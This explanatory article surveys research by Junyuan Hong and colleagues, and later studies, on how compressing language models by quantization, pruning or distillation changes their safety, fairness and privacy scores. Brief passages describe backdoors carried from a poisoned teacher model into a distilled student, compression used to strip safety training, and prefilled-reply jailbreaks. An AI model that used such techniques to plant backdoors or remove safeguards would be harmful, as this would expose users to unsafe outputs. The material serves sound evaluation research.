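# Junyuan Hong's argument that model efficiency and trustworthiness must be evaluated jointly

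## Who Junyuan Hong is, what he argues, and the terms involved

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, consist mostly of billions of numbers called weights, and they need expensive hardware to run. Compression reduces the memory or computation a trained model needs, usually by storing each weight less precisely or setting some weights to zero. Developers tend to check a compressed model with ordinary capability tests, where it often scores about as well as the original. Junyuan Hong, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, argues with fourteen co-authors that these tests are not enough.

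Hong, Duan and colleagues make this argument in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, a 2024 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that compression changes a model's safety, fairness, privacy and robustness unevenly, so that one can improve while another gets much worse. Capability scores do not reveal these changes. The added risk at very low precision, they write, "cannot be uncovered by looking at benign performance alone". By "benign performance" they mean scores on capability tests, mainly MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They conclude that anyone about to deploy a compressed model should test its trustworthiness directly.

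Some of these claims could be true and others false. If compression always lowered fairness and exam scores together, it would still be changing fairness, but the drop in exam scores would be enough to reveal the problem. And a hidden change justifies the extra testing only if the trust tests are valid. The evidence is also narrower than the general claim. The hidden losses that Hong and colleagues emphasize occur at 3 bits per weight, an extreme setting, and they recommend a full evaluation of heavily compressed models in particular.

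Calling this Hong's argument is partly a convenience, since he shares it with fourteen co-authors. The paper lists four equal contributors: Hong, Jinhao Duan, Chenhui Zhang and Zhangheng Li. The corresponding author was Bo Li of the University of Chicago. The others came from the University of Texas at Austin, Drexel, MIT, the University of Illinois, Berkeley, the Center for AI Safety and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. The Livermore researchers had their own reasons for the work. Co-author James Diffenderfer told the laboratory that its earlier work on convolutional networks, an older design used mostly for images, had shown that compression could affect accuracy and robustness. He wanted to know how far one can compress a language model before its behaviour becomes less useful.

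### Hong's career and other work

Hong studied physics and then computer science at the University of Science and Technology of China, and earned a doctorate at Michigan State University in 2023. He worked on the compression paper as a postdoctoral fellow at UT Austin under Atlas Wang, a co-author listed as Zhangyang Wang. After a period at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, he joined the National University of Singapore, which lists him as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering.

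In the research statement on his site, Hong treats computing cost, privacy and ethics as constraints that AI designers must balance against one another. He warns that pursuing one aspect of trust alone can backfire. For example, excessive privacy protection can reduce transparency, robustness or fairness. The compression paper fits that outlook, since it reports eight trust scores next to the capability score without merging them into one.

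Of Hong's other papers, the closest to the 2024 argument is *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It concerns distillation, a form of compression in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The teachers in the study were image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify any picture bearing a certain mark. The backdoor did not pass to the student when it learned from 10,000 clean images like those in the teacher's training data. Developers often lack that data, though, and use synthetic or unrelated images instead. With three methods that do this, between three and eight of the ten backdoor types reached the student and worked more than 90% of the time. The students' accuracy on unmarked pictures was similar across methods, so an ordinary accuracy test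 would have missed the problem. This closely parallels the 2024 argument, except that here an attacker planted the flaw on purpose.

Two later papers bear on the question less directly. In *LLM-PBE*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a toolkit for testing what private data leaks from language models, and found that larger models may leak training data and hidden instructions more easily. Size therefore matters to privacy, but compressing a large model would not necessarily stop the leak. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), with Hong as last and corresponding author, studied fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They found evidence that a model's safety depends on a small part of the change that safety training makes to its weights, and that fine-tuning erodes this part even when the new data are harmless. Amplifying this part before one fine-tuning on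 harmless data cut the success rate of harmful requests afterwards from 52% to 7%. Compression also alters a model's weights, typically without any check on what safety training changed.

Hong has little public work on compressing language models beyond the 2024 paper. The invited talks on his site end in September 2024 and are mostly about dementia chatbots, privacy and training methods. The talk closest to compression is from 2023, on backdoors in data-free learning. None of the 2025 papers he lists has compression in its title. His new group, the CoSTA@NUS Lab, lists its research directions as the cognitive science of AI, AI for cognitive health, and AI safety.

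Most of the other material accompanies the paper. It includes a short workshop version and VITA-Group's *Compressed Large Language Models*, a download page for the compressed models that lists Hong as the contact. The summary of the findings differs slightly between versions: the published abstract has "ethics and fairness" as what moderate compression can improve, while the abstract on Hong's own page for the paper has "privacy and fairness".

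### How compression works

The main alternative to compressing a large model is training a small one from scratch, which takes far more computing time. Hong and colleagues say that training the two smallest models in Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, took around half a million GPU hours in total. Compressing a 13-billion-parameter model to 4 bits takes about half an hour on a single GPU, and the compressed model runs more than three times as fast as the original.

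Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory, because a model's size in bytes is roughly the number of weights (for this purpose, its parameters) times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

| Weights | Bits per weight | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 16 (dense model) | 26 GB |
| 13 billion | 8 | 13 GB |
| 13 billion | 4 | 6.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 3 | 4.9 GB |
| 7 billion | 16 (dense model) | 14 GB |

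A dense model is the original, with all its weights at 16-bit precision. Real compressed files are slightly larger than the table's figures because they also store scaling factors. At 8 bits, the large model needs about as much memory as a dense model with half as many weights. Someone with a 16 GB graphics card could therefore choose either, and the 2024 study starts from that choice.

The compression in the table is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of 256 fixed values at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits, and eight at 3 bits. If those values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.05 becomes about 0.051 at 8 bits, 0.067 at 4 bits, and 0.14 at 3 bits, nearly three times its original value.

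Some rounding errors matter far more than others, and the two quantization methods in the study handle this differently. Both first run a calibration set, a small sample of 128 text entries, through the model.

GPTQ rounds a model's weights one layer at a time, preserving each layer's output as closely as possible. For a layer with original weights W and inputs X produced by the calibration text, it chooses rounded weights Ŵ that minimize the difference between ŴX and WX. As it rounds some weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to cancel part of the error.

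AWQ identifies the most important weights from the activations, the numbers that are multiplied by the weights as the model processes text. It then rescales those weights before rounding so that they lose less precision. Hong and colleagues suggest that GPTQ may fit the calibration text too closely and so distort how the model handles unfamiliar text, which would help explain why AWQ performed better in some of their tests.

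Pruning sets weights to zero. The study uses a 2:4 pattern, which keeps two of every four consecutive weights. Certain chips can skip zeros arranged this way, whereas zeros scattered at random save little time on ordinary hardware. If four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, the simplest method, magnitude pruning, keeps the two largest in absolute size, 0.9 and 0.4. Another method, Wanda, multiplies the absolute size of each weight by the typical size of its input, measured on the calibration set. If the inputs are 1, 10, 1 and 1, the products are 0.9, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.05, so Wanda keeps 0.9 and −0.1.

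With those inputs, the four weights give a weighted sum of 0.35 before pruning, 1.3 after magnitude pruning, and −0.1 after Wanda. Wanda's result is closer to the original, though neither method preserves it. SparseGPT, the third pruning method in the study, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

Models can also be compressed by low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones, or by distillation, which trains a student model, as in Hong's 2023 paper. The 2024 study leaves both out and concentrates on methods that need no further training, because they are easiest to apply to large models.

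The calibration data may be one reason compression could preserve a model's exam scores but not its safety. For SparseGPT, Hong and colleagues drew their calibration sets at random from C4, a large collection of web text. Ordinary web pages rarely resemble abusive requests, so a method that preserves a layer's output on those pages may not preserve the model's response to such requests. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not separate the effect of calibration data from other possible causes.

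### What the study counts as trust

The trust scores come from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 to examine OpenAI's GPT models. It covers eight trust dimensions with 33 test cases and scores each dimension from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The table gives one task for each dimension, as described by Hong and colleagues.

| Trust dimension | Example of a task | What earns a good score |
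|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | A user asks whether the model agrees that immigrants are ruining the country, after hidden instructions tell it to hate immigrants | Disagreeing or declining |
| Toxicity | A prompt tries to draw out abusive text, and an automated rater scores the reply | Less abusive text |
| Privacy | A prompt asks for a private email address that appears in a public collection of emails by employees of the company Enron | Not producing the address |
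| Fairness | The model predicts people's incomes from their personal details | Similar error rates for men and women |
| Ethics | The model judges an immoral act whose description ends "But it was accidental." | Still recognizing the act as wrong |
| Adversarial robustness | The model classifies a sentence in which someone has swapped words to mislead it | The correct label |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | The model judges the sentiment of a sentence rewritten in an unusual style | The correct label |
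| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | The prompt includes worked examples that contain a planted trigger or a false pattern | The correct answer despite the examples |

Several of these dimensions are narrower than their names imply. The ethics tasks test whether a model can recognize a wrong act in a description, not whether it would help someone commit one. The fairness score is based on income prediction, and its main measure is the equalized odds difference, the gap between men and women in how often the model makes correct and incorrect positive predictions. A model could score well on this measure and still treat men and women differently when it writes job references.

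Each score also combines quite different tasks, so it can hide differences in how a model does on them. The privacy score, for instance, combines the Enron emails with two other tests. In one, the user mentions personal details, such as a social security number, and the model must not repeat them later in the conversation. The other checks whether the model understands words like "confidentially". Hong and colleagues found that AWQ at low precision leaked more personal details but was good at recognizing private matters, while GPTQ showed the opposite trend.

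Hong and colleagues also measure the refusal rate, in addition to the eight trust measures. Many of the tasks allow only certain replies, such as "agree" or "disagree", and they count any other reply as a refusal. The refusal rate therefore includes both actual refusals and confused replies. Refusals also affect the trust scores, since they count as safe in the privacy tests and as wrong answers in the adversarial robustness tests.

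## The 2024 experiment: what compression did to three models

Hong and colleagues compressed three models with 13 billion parameters each. Llama 2 13B is a base model that Meta trained to continue text, using two trillion tokens (words and word fragments) and no safety training. Llama 2 13B Chat also had instruction tuning, where a model learns from example conversations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it learns from people's ratings of its answers. Vicuna 13B, which VITA-Group lists as version 1.3, is based on the first generation of Llama and had only instruction tuning. The three had similar MMLU scores, but Llama 2 Chat beat Vicuna on all eight trust dimensions before compression.

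The team pruned each model with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda, always in the 2:4 pattern, and quantized it with GPTQ and AWQ to 8, 4 and 3 bits. They compared each copy's MMLU and trust scores with those of the dense model and counted a drop of more than 5 points as a real loss, a cut-off based on convention rather than a statistical test. They did repeat some of the runs that depend on calibration text (SparseGPT and the 3-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama 2 Chat) with three random samples each.

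### Three ways to fill the same memory

Hong and colleagues first compared 13B models that had been halved in size by 8-bit quantization or 2:4 pruning with the 7B model that each family's developers had trained separately. The table shows the results for Llama 2 Chat, in points gained or lost relative to the dense 13B model.

| Measure | Dense 7B | 8-bit AWQ | 8-bit GPTQ | SparseGPT | Wanda | Magnitude pruning |
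|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −13.3 | −17.9 | −19.2 |
| Adversarial robustness | +9.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +3.1 | +2.4 | +9.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | +8.4 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −7.9 | −14.3 | −7.5 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | −9.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 | −16.8 | −16.4 | −14.3 |
| Ethics | −5.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −14.8 | −31.8 | −40.2 |
| Fairness | +6.1 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.4 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
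| Toxicity | −1.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −10.2 | −31.7 | −31.6 |
| Privacy | +3.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −7.2 | −14.7 | −6.3 |
| Stereotype | −7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −10.6 | −5.0 | −22.3 |

Almost nothing changed at 8 bits. Across all three models and both methods, the largest drop on any measure was 2.0 points, on fairness for the base model under GPTQ. The only large change was an improvement of 20.1 points in Vicuna's toxicity score under GPTQ. The paper does not explain this gain. AWQ moved the same score by only 0.1 points, so the gain may be specific to that one compressed copy.

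The 7B models are harder to rank. Each of the three beat its 13B counterpart by more than 5 points on three or four trust dimensions, always including fairness. Hong and colleagues write that the 13B models were consistently better on MMLU, ethics and adversarial demonstrations, but their figures support this only for MMLU. The 7B Vicuna scored 6.0 points higher than the 13B version on ethics and 0.7 points higher on adversarial demonstrations.

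An 8-bit copy keeps both the strengths and the weaknesses of the 13B model. For Llama 2 Chat, it scores about 6 points higher than the 7B model on MMLU and 8 higher on stereotype, but about 9 lower on adversarial robustness and 8 lower on robustness to unusual text. A buyer who looked only at MMLU would choose the 13B model without learning that it is less robust. That supports testing trustworthiness separately from capability, even though compression itself did no harm here.

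Differences between sizes were much larger for the base model. The 7B version scored 52.3 points higher than the larger version on stereotype and 34.0 points lower on adversarial robustness. The paper suggests that safety training may make behaviour more stable across sizes, but this is a guess because the comparison includes only one untuned pair.

Pruning did serious, obvious damage. All nine pruned models lost between 13 and 26 points on MMLU. The paper reports that pruning lowered scores by over 5 points on at least three dimensions, but for the base model this is true only if MMLU counts as one of them. SparseGPT, for instance, lowered that model's scores by 17.3 points on out-of-distribution robustness and 13.0 on ethics, and no other trust score fell by more than 5.

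Pruning therefore gives little support to the claim that capability tests miss the risk. A developer who ran either MMLU or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, would also have noticed the damage to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, the model's score fell from 61.4 to 40.6 on MMLU and from 76.8 to 19.5 on GSM8K after Wanda removed half its weights.

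MMLU scores could not show which kinds of trustworthiness had changed, or in which direction. Pruned copies of Vicuna gained 22 to 28 points on fairness while their MMLU scores fell by 15 to 22 points.

### Down to 4 and 3 bits

Hong and colleagues tested higher compression mainly on Llama 2 13B Chat. At 4 bits, no measure fell by more than 5 points with either method, and the fairness and ethics scores rose. The 4-bit model needs less than half the memory of the dense 7B model, yet it did better on MMLU, ethics, stereotype and adversarial demonstrations. They call 4-bit precision a "sweet spot".

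At 3 bits, GPTQ lost about 8 points on MMLU, but about 50 on toxicity and 30 on out-of-distribution robustness. AWQ lost only about 3 points on MMLU and stayed within 5 points on six trust dimensions. It failed on the other two, fairness and adversarial demonstrations, losing about 10 points on fairness.

The paper's text and chart disagree about the 3-bit results behind the claim about hidden risk. In the March 2024 preprint's chart, which shows the results for each calibration sample, GPTQ loses less than 1 point on toxicity, gains 11 to 13 on out-of-distribution robustness, and loses 37 to 40 on privacy. Mislabelled columns cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because the text reports two GPTQ losses above 17 points and each run in the chart has only one. For AWQ, the chart shows that fairness and adversarial demonstrations barely change, while ethics falls by 13 to 17 points and stereotype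 by as much as 12.

The appendix supports the text on GPTQ and toxicity, with worse results in almost all of the eight settings tested. It gives less support on AWQ, since it describes the 3-bit loss on adversarial demonstrations as marginal. The text and the chart both show each method losing about 10 points or more on some trust dimension at 3 bits, but they differ on which dimension.

### Why GPTQ failed at 3 bits

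Hong and colleagues examined the two worst GPTQ failures and proposed a single cause, a loss of the ability to follow instructions.

In the toxicity test, Llama 2 Chat had standing instructions not to include toxic content. The 3-bit GPTQ copy answered about 80% of the prompts, while the less compressed versions answered between 10% and 60%. Much of the dense model's good score therefore came from declining to answer, and Hong and his coauthors conclude that the 3-bit copy was not following its instructions.

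In the out-of-distribution test, the model had to label a sentence "positive" or "negative". The 3-bit copy often replied "pos" or "neg", or gave no answer, and the benchmark counted these as failures. Some of the 30-point loss may reflect a broken answer format rather than a reduced ability to judge sentences in an unusual style. Although a person would understand "neg", software that expects the full word would not recognize it.

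To check the diagnosis, the authors ran MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers from 1 to 10 in 80 multi-turn conversations on tasks such as writing and role-play.

| Precision of Llama 2 13B Chat | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (dense model) | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 8 bits | 6.85 | 6.99 |
| 4 bits | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| 3 bits | 2.89 | 6.42 |

The drop to 2.89 is consistent with the diagnosis but does not establish it. A model that scores this low is failing at most of what users ask of it, and following instructions is only part of that. MT-Bench also does not show whether the model separately stopped refusing abusive requests. Distinguishing these explanations would require a copy of the model that still follows ordinary instructions well but no longer refuses abusive ones.

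The same scores weaken a warning in the paper. Hong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use GPTQ to remove a model's safety training while lowering its MMLU score by a moderate 8 points, but the attacker would be left with a model that can barely hold a conversation.

### Would a better capability test have caught it?

MT-Bench is itself a test of benign performance, since it scores answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and correctness. Anyone who ran it on the 3-bit GPTQ copy would have rejected that copy without any trust tests. Even on MMLU, the copy's drop of about 8 points exceeded the authors' threshold of 5. MMLU still greatly understated the damage, probably because a model only has to pick one of four options. The GPTQ result is good evidence that MMLU alone is too narrow, but it does not show that capability tests in general would miss the problem.

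The AWQ results are stronger evidence for Hong's argument. The 3-bit AWQ copy lost about 3 points on MMLU and scored 6.42 on MT-Bench, close to the 6.55 of the 4-bit GPTQ copy, which had no trust loss above 5 points. Based on these two capability tests, a developer would have had little reason to accept one copy and reject the other. Yet according to the paper's text, the 3-bit AWQ copy failed on fairness and adversarial demonstrations. This evidence comes from one model at one precision, however, and the paper's chart doesn't match its text on which dimensions failed.

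*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides more examples. Kadadekar tested whether stable quality can justify skipping safety tests, using 51 combinations of model and precision from six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar labelled a compressed model a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points.

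Nine combinations met that definition. Seven were among the eleven 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5. Because an AI model had judged the answers, Kadadekar had a second one, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of them, and all nine combinations still counted as hidden dangers.

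These results are worse than anything Hong and colleagues saw at 4 bits. Model size may be part of the reason. Refusal fell by 62 to 68 points in Llama 3.2 1B, 21 to 23 in Llama 3.2 3B, and 12 to 16 in Mistral 7B. A 13B model might lose even less. The tests also differ, since none of the eight dimensions in the 2024 study directly measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

The MT-Bench objection applies here too. The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference answer, and Kadadekar kept MMLU out of the comparison. A more demanding capability test might have flagged some of the nine, but it seems unlikely to have flagged them all, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests without getting worse at ordinary ones.

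### What the averages conceal

The trust scores can also hide losses, because *DecodingTrust* mixes existing benchmarks with prompts its developers wrote to provoke failures. The breakdowns in Hong and colleagues' appendix show why this matters.

The stereotype test uses three kinds of standing instructions. One tells the model to be a helpful assistant, another tells it to be rude and disregard human morals, and the third adds a prejudice, as in the immigrant example. Llama 2 Chat scored well under the two hostile instructions because it mostly refused to answer, and quantization hardly changed those results. Under the ordinary instruction, though, both AWQ and GPTQ made the model agree with stereotypes significantly more often. "Decoding Compressed Trust" points out that most people would use the model this way.

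The overall score can miss this. If the three kinds of prompt count equally, a model that loses 12 points under the ordinary instruction and stays the same under the other two drops by 4 points on average, within the 5-point threshold. The 4-bit model's pass on stereotype is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

At lower precision, AWQ increased leakage of personal details from conversations by about 10%. The overall privacy score also understates this problem, because the same compressed models withheld private training data about as well as the dense model did. The leak matters far more than the overall score to a company whose customers type in their account details.

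The adversarial robustness score also combines gains and losses. Compressing Llama 2 Chat to 3 bits with AWQ improved its accuracy by nearly 10% on a sentiment test with adversarially altered sentences, but slightly reduced it on spotting duplicate questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With adversarial demonstrations, lower precision made the model more vulnerable to planted triggers and false patterns, but sometimes helped when the misleading example was a near copy of the question with a different answer.

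An average across dimensions can hide even more. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern and scored it on four dimensions of another benchmark, TrustLLM. Its overall score fell by only 4 points, from 59.5 to 55.3, but robustness fell by 24 points and ethics by 22, while fairness rose by 36.

### How far the results carry

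Every compressed model in the 2024 study started with 13 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether larger or smaller models tolerate compression better. For 3- and 4-bit quantization, the study reports only overall scores for the base model and Vicuna. All the task-by-task breakdowns, and the MT-Bench scores, are for Llama 2 13B Chat.

That model may also be an unusual test case, because it refused so many prompts that a change in its willingness to answer could move several scores at once. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones do not always fail in the same way. Lin and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to 3 bits. Neither lost more than 4 points on any of the four dimensions. However, they used a different test, which did not include toxicity, where GPTQ had done worst in 2024.

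*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found instead that models tended to become less toxic as quantization grew more aggressive. The 50-point collapse of 3-bit GPTQ therefore looks like a failure of one method on one model rather than a general effect of low precision.

The comparison between small models and compressed larger ones has held up better. Lin and colleagues repeated it with four models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, which scored between 45 and 52 overall, while 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 63 to 64. The compressed model again did not score higher in every category, as SmolLM2 360M, the smallest of the four, beat it on privacy by at least 8 points.

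## Hong's advice on choosing a compression method, tested by later benchmarks

Hong and colleagues end their paper by advising developers to prefer quantization to pruning, to start from a trustworthy dense model, and to fully evaluate any heavily compressed model whose weights depend on a random calibration set. Their recommendations don't include the "sweet spot" at 4 bits, but it is probably the finding most developers would act on. Later studies mostly support choosing quantization and starting from a good model. They give less support to treating 4 bits as safe, and they suggest that moderately compressed models need the full evaluation too.

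### Quantization or pruning

In 2024 tests, pruning did a lot of harm and 8-bit quantization did almost none. *UniComp*, the broadest later test of Hong's advice, compares seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. Thirty of the datasets measure reliability and follow TrustLLM, the benchmark that Lin and colleagues also used. *UniComp* mainly tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The techniques include four from the 2024 study: SparseGPT, Wanda, GPTQ and AWQ. The fifth, SmoothQuant, rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. The last two, Minitron and Low-Rank Clone, are forms of distillation. Each score is a percentage of the dense model's score, so 100 means the compressed model matched the dense one.

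| Method | Llama: knowledge | Llama: safety | Llama: fairness | Qwen: knowledge | Qwen: safety | Qwen: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 102.6 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 | 101.9 | 70.0 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 67.0 |
| Wanda, any half of the weights | 83.7 | 100.7 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 76.7 | 58.2 |
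| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 61.1 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 75.1 |
| SparseGPT, any half of the weights | 85.5 | 100.9 | 70.9 | 93.4 | 78.3 | 67.1 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 67.7 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 85.2 | 92.3 | 57.5 |

Quantization preserves knowledge much better than pruning does. For safety and fairness, the better choice depends on the model. Quantizing with AWQ kept all of Qwen's fairness score but only two-thirds of Llama's. Pruning half of the weights with Wanda, in no fixed pattern, kept all of Llama's safety score but only 77% of Qwen's. Every pruned copy of Llama kept more of its fairness score than the copies quantized with AWQ and SmoothQuant.

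The pruned models' safety scores may be misleading, though. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama scored 27.6% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, yet it kept 96% of its safety score. A model that badly damaged may fail to carry out a harmful request simply because it fails at most tasks.

Llama's average across all six reliability scores was 91 to 92 for the quantized copies and 89 to 90 for the two copies that had half their weights pruned in no fixed pattern. This gap is small, so most of the case for quantization comes from capability and size. AWQ kept 87% of Llama's reasoning score and Wanda kept 40%, and the 4-bit files took up 5.4 GB while the pruned ones stayed at 15 GB. Pruning's one practical advantage was speed. Llama pruned in the 2:4 pattern produced over 70,000 tokens per second, compared with about 41,000 for the dense model and the 4-bit copies. A company serving many users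 at once might care more about speed than file size.

Lin and colleagues also prefer quantization to pruning, based on a different set of trust dimensions. Pruning with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern lowered the overall trust score of Gemma 1.1 7B from 64.0 to 53.9, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 55.2 to 51.6. Quantizing the same Qwen model to 4 bits changed its score by less than half a point.

The studies disagree about which quantization method to use. Hong and colleagues found AWQ more reliable, and *UniComp* found that it preserved safety better than GPTQ on both models. Lin and colleagues, who did not test safety, recommend GPTQ. Their 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B scored 66.6 overall and the AWQ copy 63.3, but AWQ scored higher on Llama 3.2 1B.

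Distillation was the least predictable option. Low-Rank Clone raised Qwen's fairness score to 124% of the original and cut its safety score to 72%. The two Minitron models kept only 62% and 70% of Llama's privacy score. Making a distilled model took an estimated 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster, compared with 10 to 17 minutes for quantization.

### Low-rank factorization

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) extended the 2024 study to low-rank factorization. This method replaces an n × m table of weights with two thinner tables, n × r and r × m, which together hold r(n + m) weights. For example, a 5,120 × 5,120 table has about 26 million weights, and choosing r = 1,280 halves that.

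Their main experiment compressed the base version of Llama 2 13B to half its size with three methods, SVD, FWSVD and BASEL. They then ran privacy, adversarial robustness, ethics and fairness tests modelled on DecodingTrust, and repeated this on Qwen2.5 7B.

On Llama, every compressed copy leaked less training data than the original. But every copy revealed more of the personal details that a user had mentioned in conversation, except when the prompt included examples of successful leaks, in which case leakage fell by 1 to 4%. Accuracy at judging immoral acts dropped by up to 40% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and adding examples recovered part of the loss. BASEL left fairness almost unchanged, while the other two methods made it worse.

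Asante and colleagues blame the conversational leaks on damage to the model's safety mechanisms, an explanation that is hard to apply to a base model with no safety training. Their finding that compression usually improves adversarial robustness depends on measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy between clean and altered sentences. By that measure, a model that falls from 70% to 55% scores as more robust than one that falls from 90% to 60%, because it loses 15 points rather than 30, even though it gets more of the altered sentences wrong.

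The privacy result is the most useful for Hong's argument because the same compressed models improved on one kind of leakage and mostly got worse on the other.

### How well capability predicts trust

*UniComp* also tests the 2024 paper's central claim, that capability scores cannot reveal the damage to trustworthiness. It ranks 17 combinations of model and method by how much capability they kept, then measures how closely that ranking matches their ranking on each reliability dimension. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

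| Dimension | Rank correlation with retained capability |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness, robustness and ethics | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Fairness | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.33 |
| Safety | −0.04 |

A developer who saw a model's capability collapse would have been right to expect problems with its truthfulness, robustness and ethics, which goes against the broadest version of Hong's claim. But capability was a poor guide to fairness, privacy and safety, as Hong and his co-authors would predict.

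The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because 17 combinations are too few to show that a correlation is zero. At this sample size, a correlation must reach roughly 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the combinations were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.7 for fairness and from −0.5 to 0.45 for safety. The real uncertainty is larger, because all 17 combinations come from two base models and so are not independent.

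A correlation across all methods is also of limited use to a developer, because it includes models nobody would deploy, such as a pruned model that guesses at MMLU questions. The practical risk is a compressed model that keeps its knowledge score but becomes less trustworthy, and one clear case is enough to show that this risk exists. The AWQ copy of Llama kept 99.8% of the original's knowledge score but only 67.5% of its fairness score, so it looks like such a case, provided that the fairness test measures something real.

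### The dispute over safety at 4 bits

The 4-bit versions of Llama 2 13B Chat passed the 2024 trust tests, but those tests did not directly measure whether models refuse dangerous requests, and studies that do measure this disagree.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) asked two models 1,067 difficult safety questions and had a third model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged safe. QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM are newer quantization methods.

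| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. A 2-bit copy of Llama made with AQLM was safer than the 4-bit copy made with QuIP#. Five linguists rated some of the Llama answers by hand and also found that QUIK had not made the model less safe. They rated 90.8% of its answers safe, compared with 90.6% for the dense model.

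Losses were much larger in the seven AWQ and GPTQ copies that Kadadekar counted as hidden dangers. In the same study, however, the refusal rate never changed by more than 3 points with Q4_K_M, a roughly 4-bit format for running models on personal computers. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, and report that quantization consistently made it worse. By contrast, Prasad and Pal (2026) found close to neutral results at 4 bits in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*.

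Kaya (2026) gives the best explanation so far in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. The study compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies and found two changes in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by about 6 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

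Qwen2.5 3B became easier to push into harmful answers. When Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. By Kaya's hand labels, the increase was 19 points rather than 6, with a wide margin of error. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

To test whether any errors of that size would have had the same effect, Kaya made six copies of each of the two models that changed, with random errors as large as the real rounding errors. The average effect was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama), though individual Llama copies moved by as much as 7 points in either direction. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion, and reversing their sign appeared to reverse the effect. So each change came from the exact pattern of rounding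 errors in that copy, and a different 4-bit method produces a different pattern. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen but not in Llama, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither.

If that holds for larger models, the earlier audits may all be right about the copies they tested, and "4-bit" would be too broad a label for a safety recommendation. The 2024 result shows that two methods worked acceptably on one model, but developers can't assume it applies to other models or methods. Eight bits still looks like the safer default, since none of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. But SmoothQuant at 8 bits kept only about 70% of the fairness score in *UniComp*, perhaps because it rounds activations as well as weights.

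### Starting from a trustworthy model

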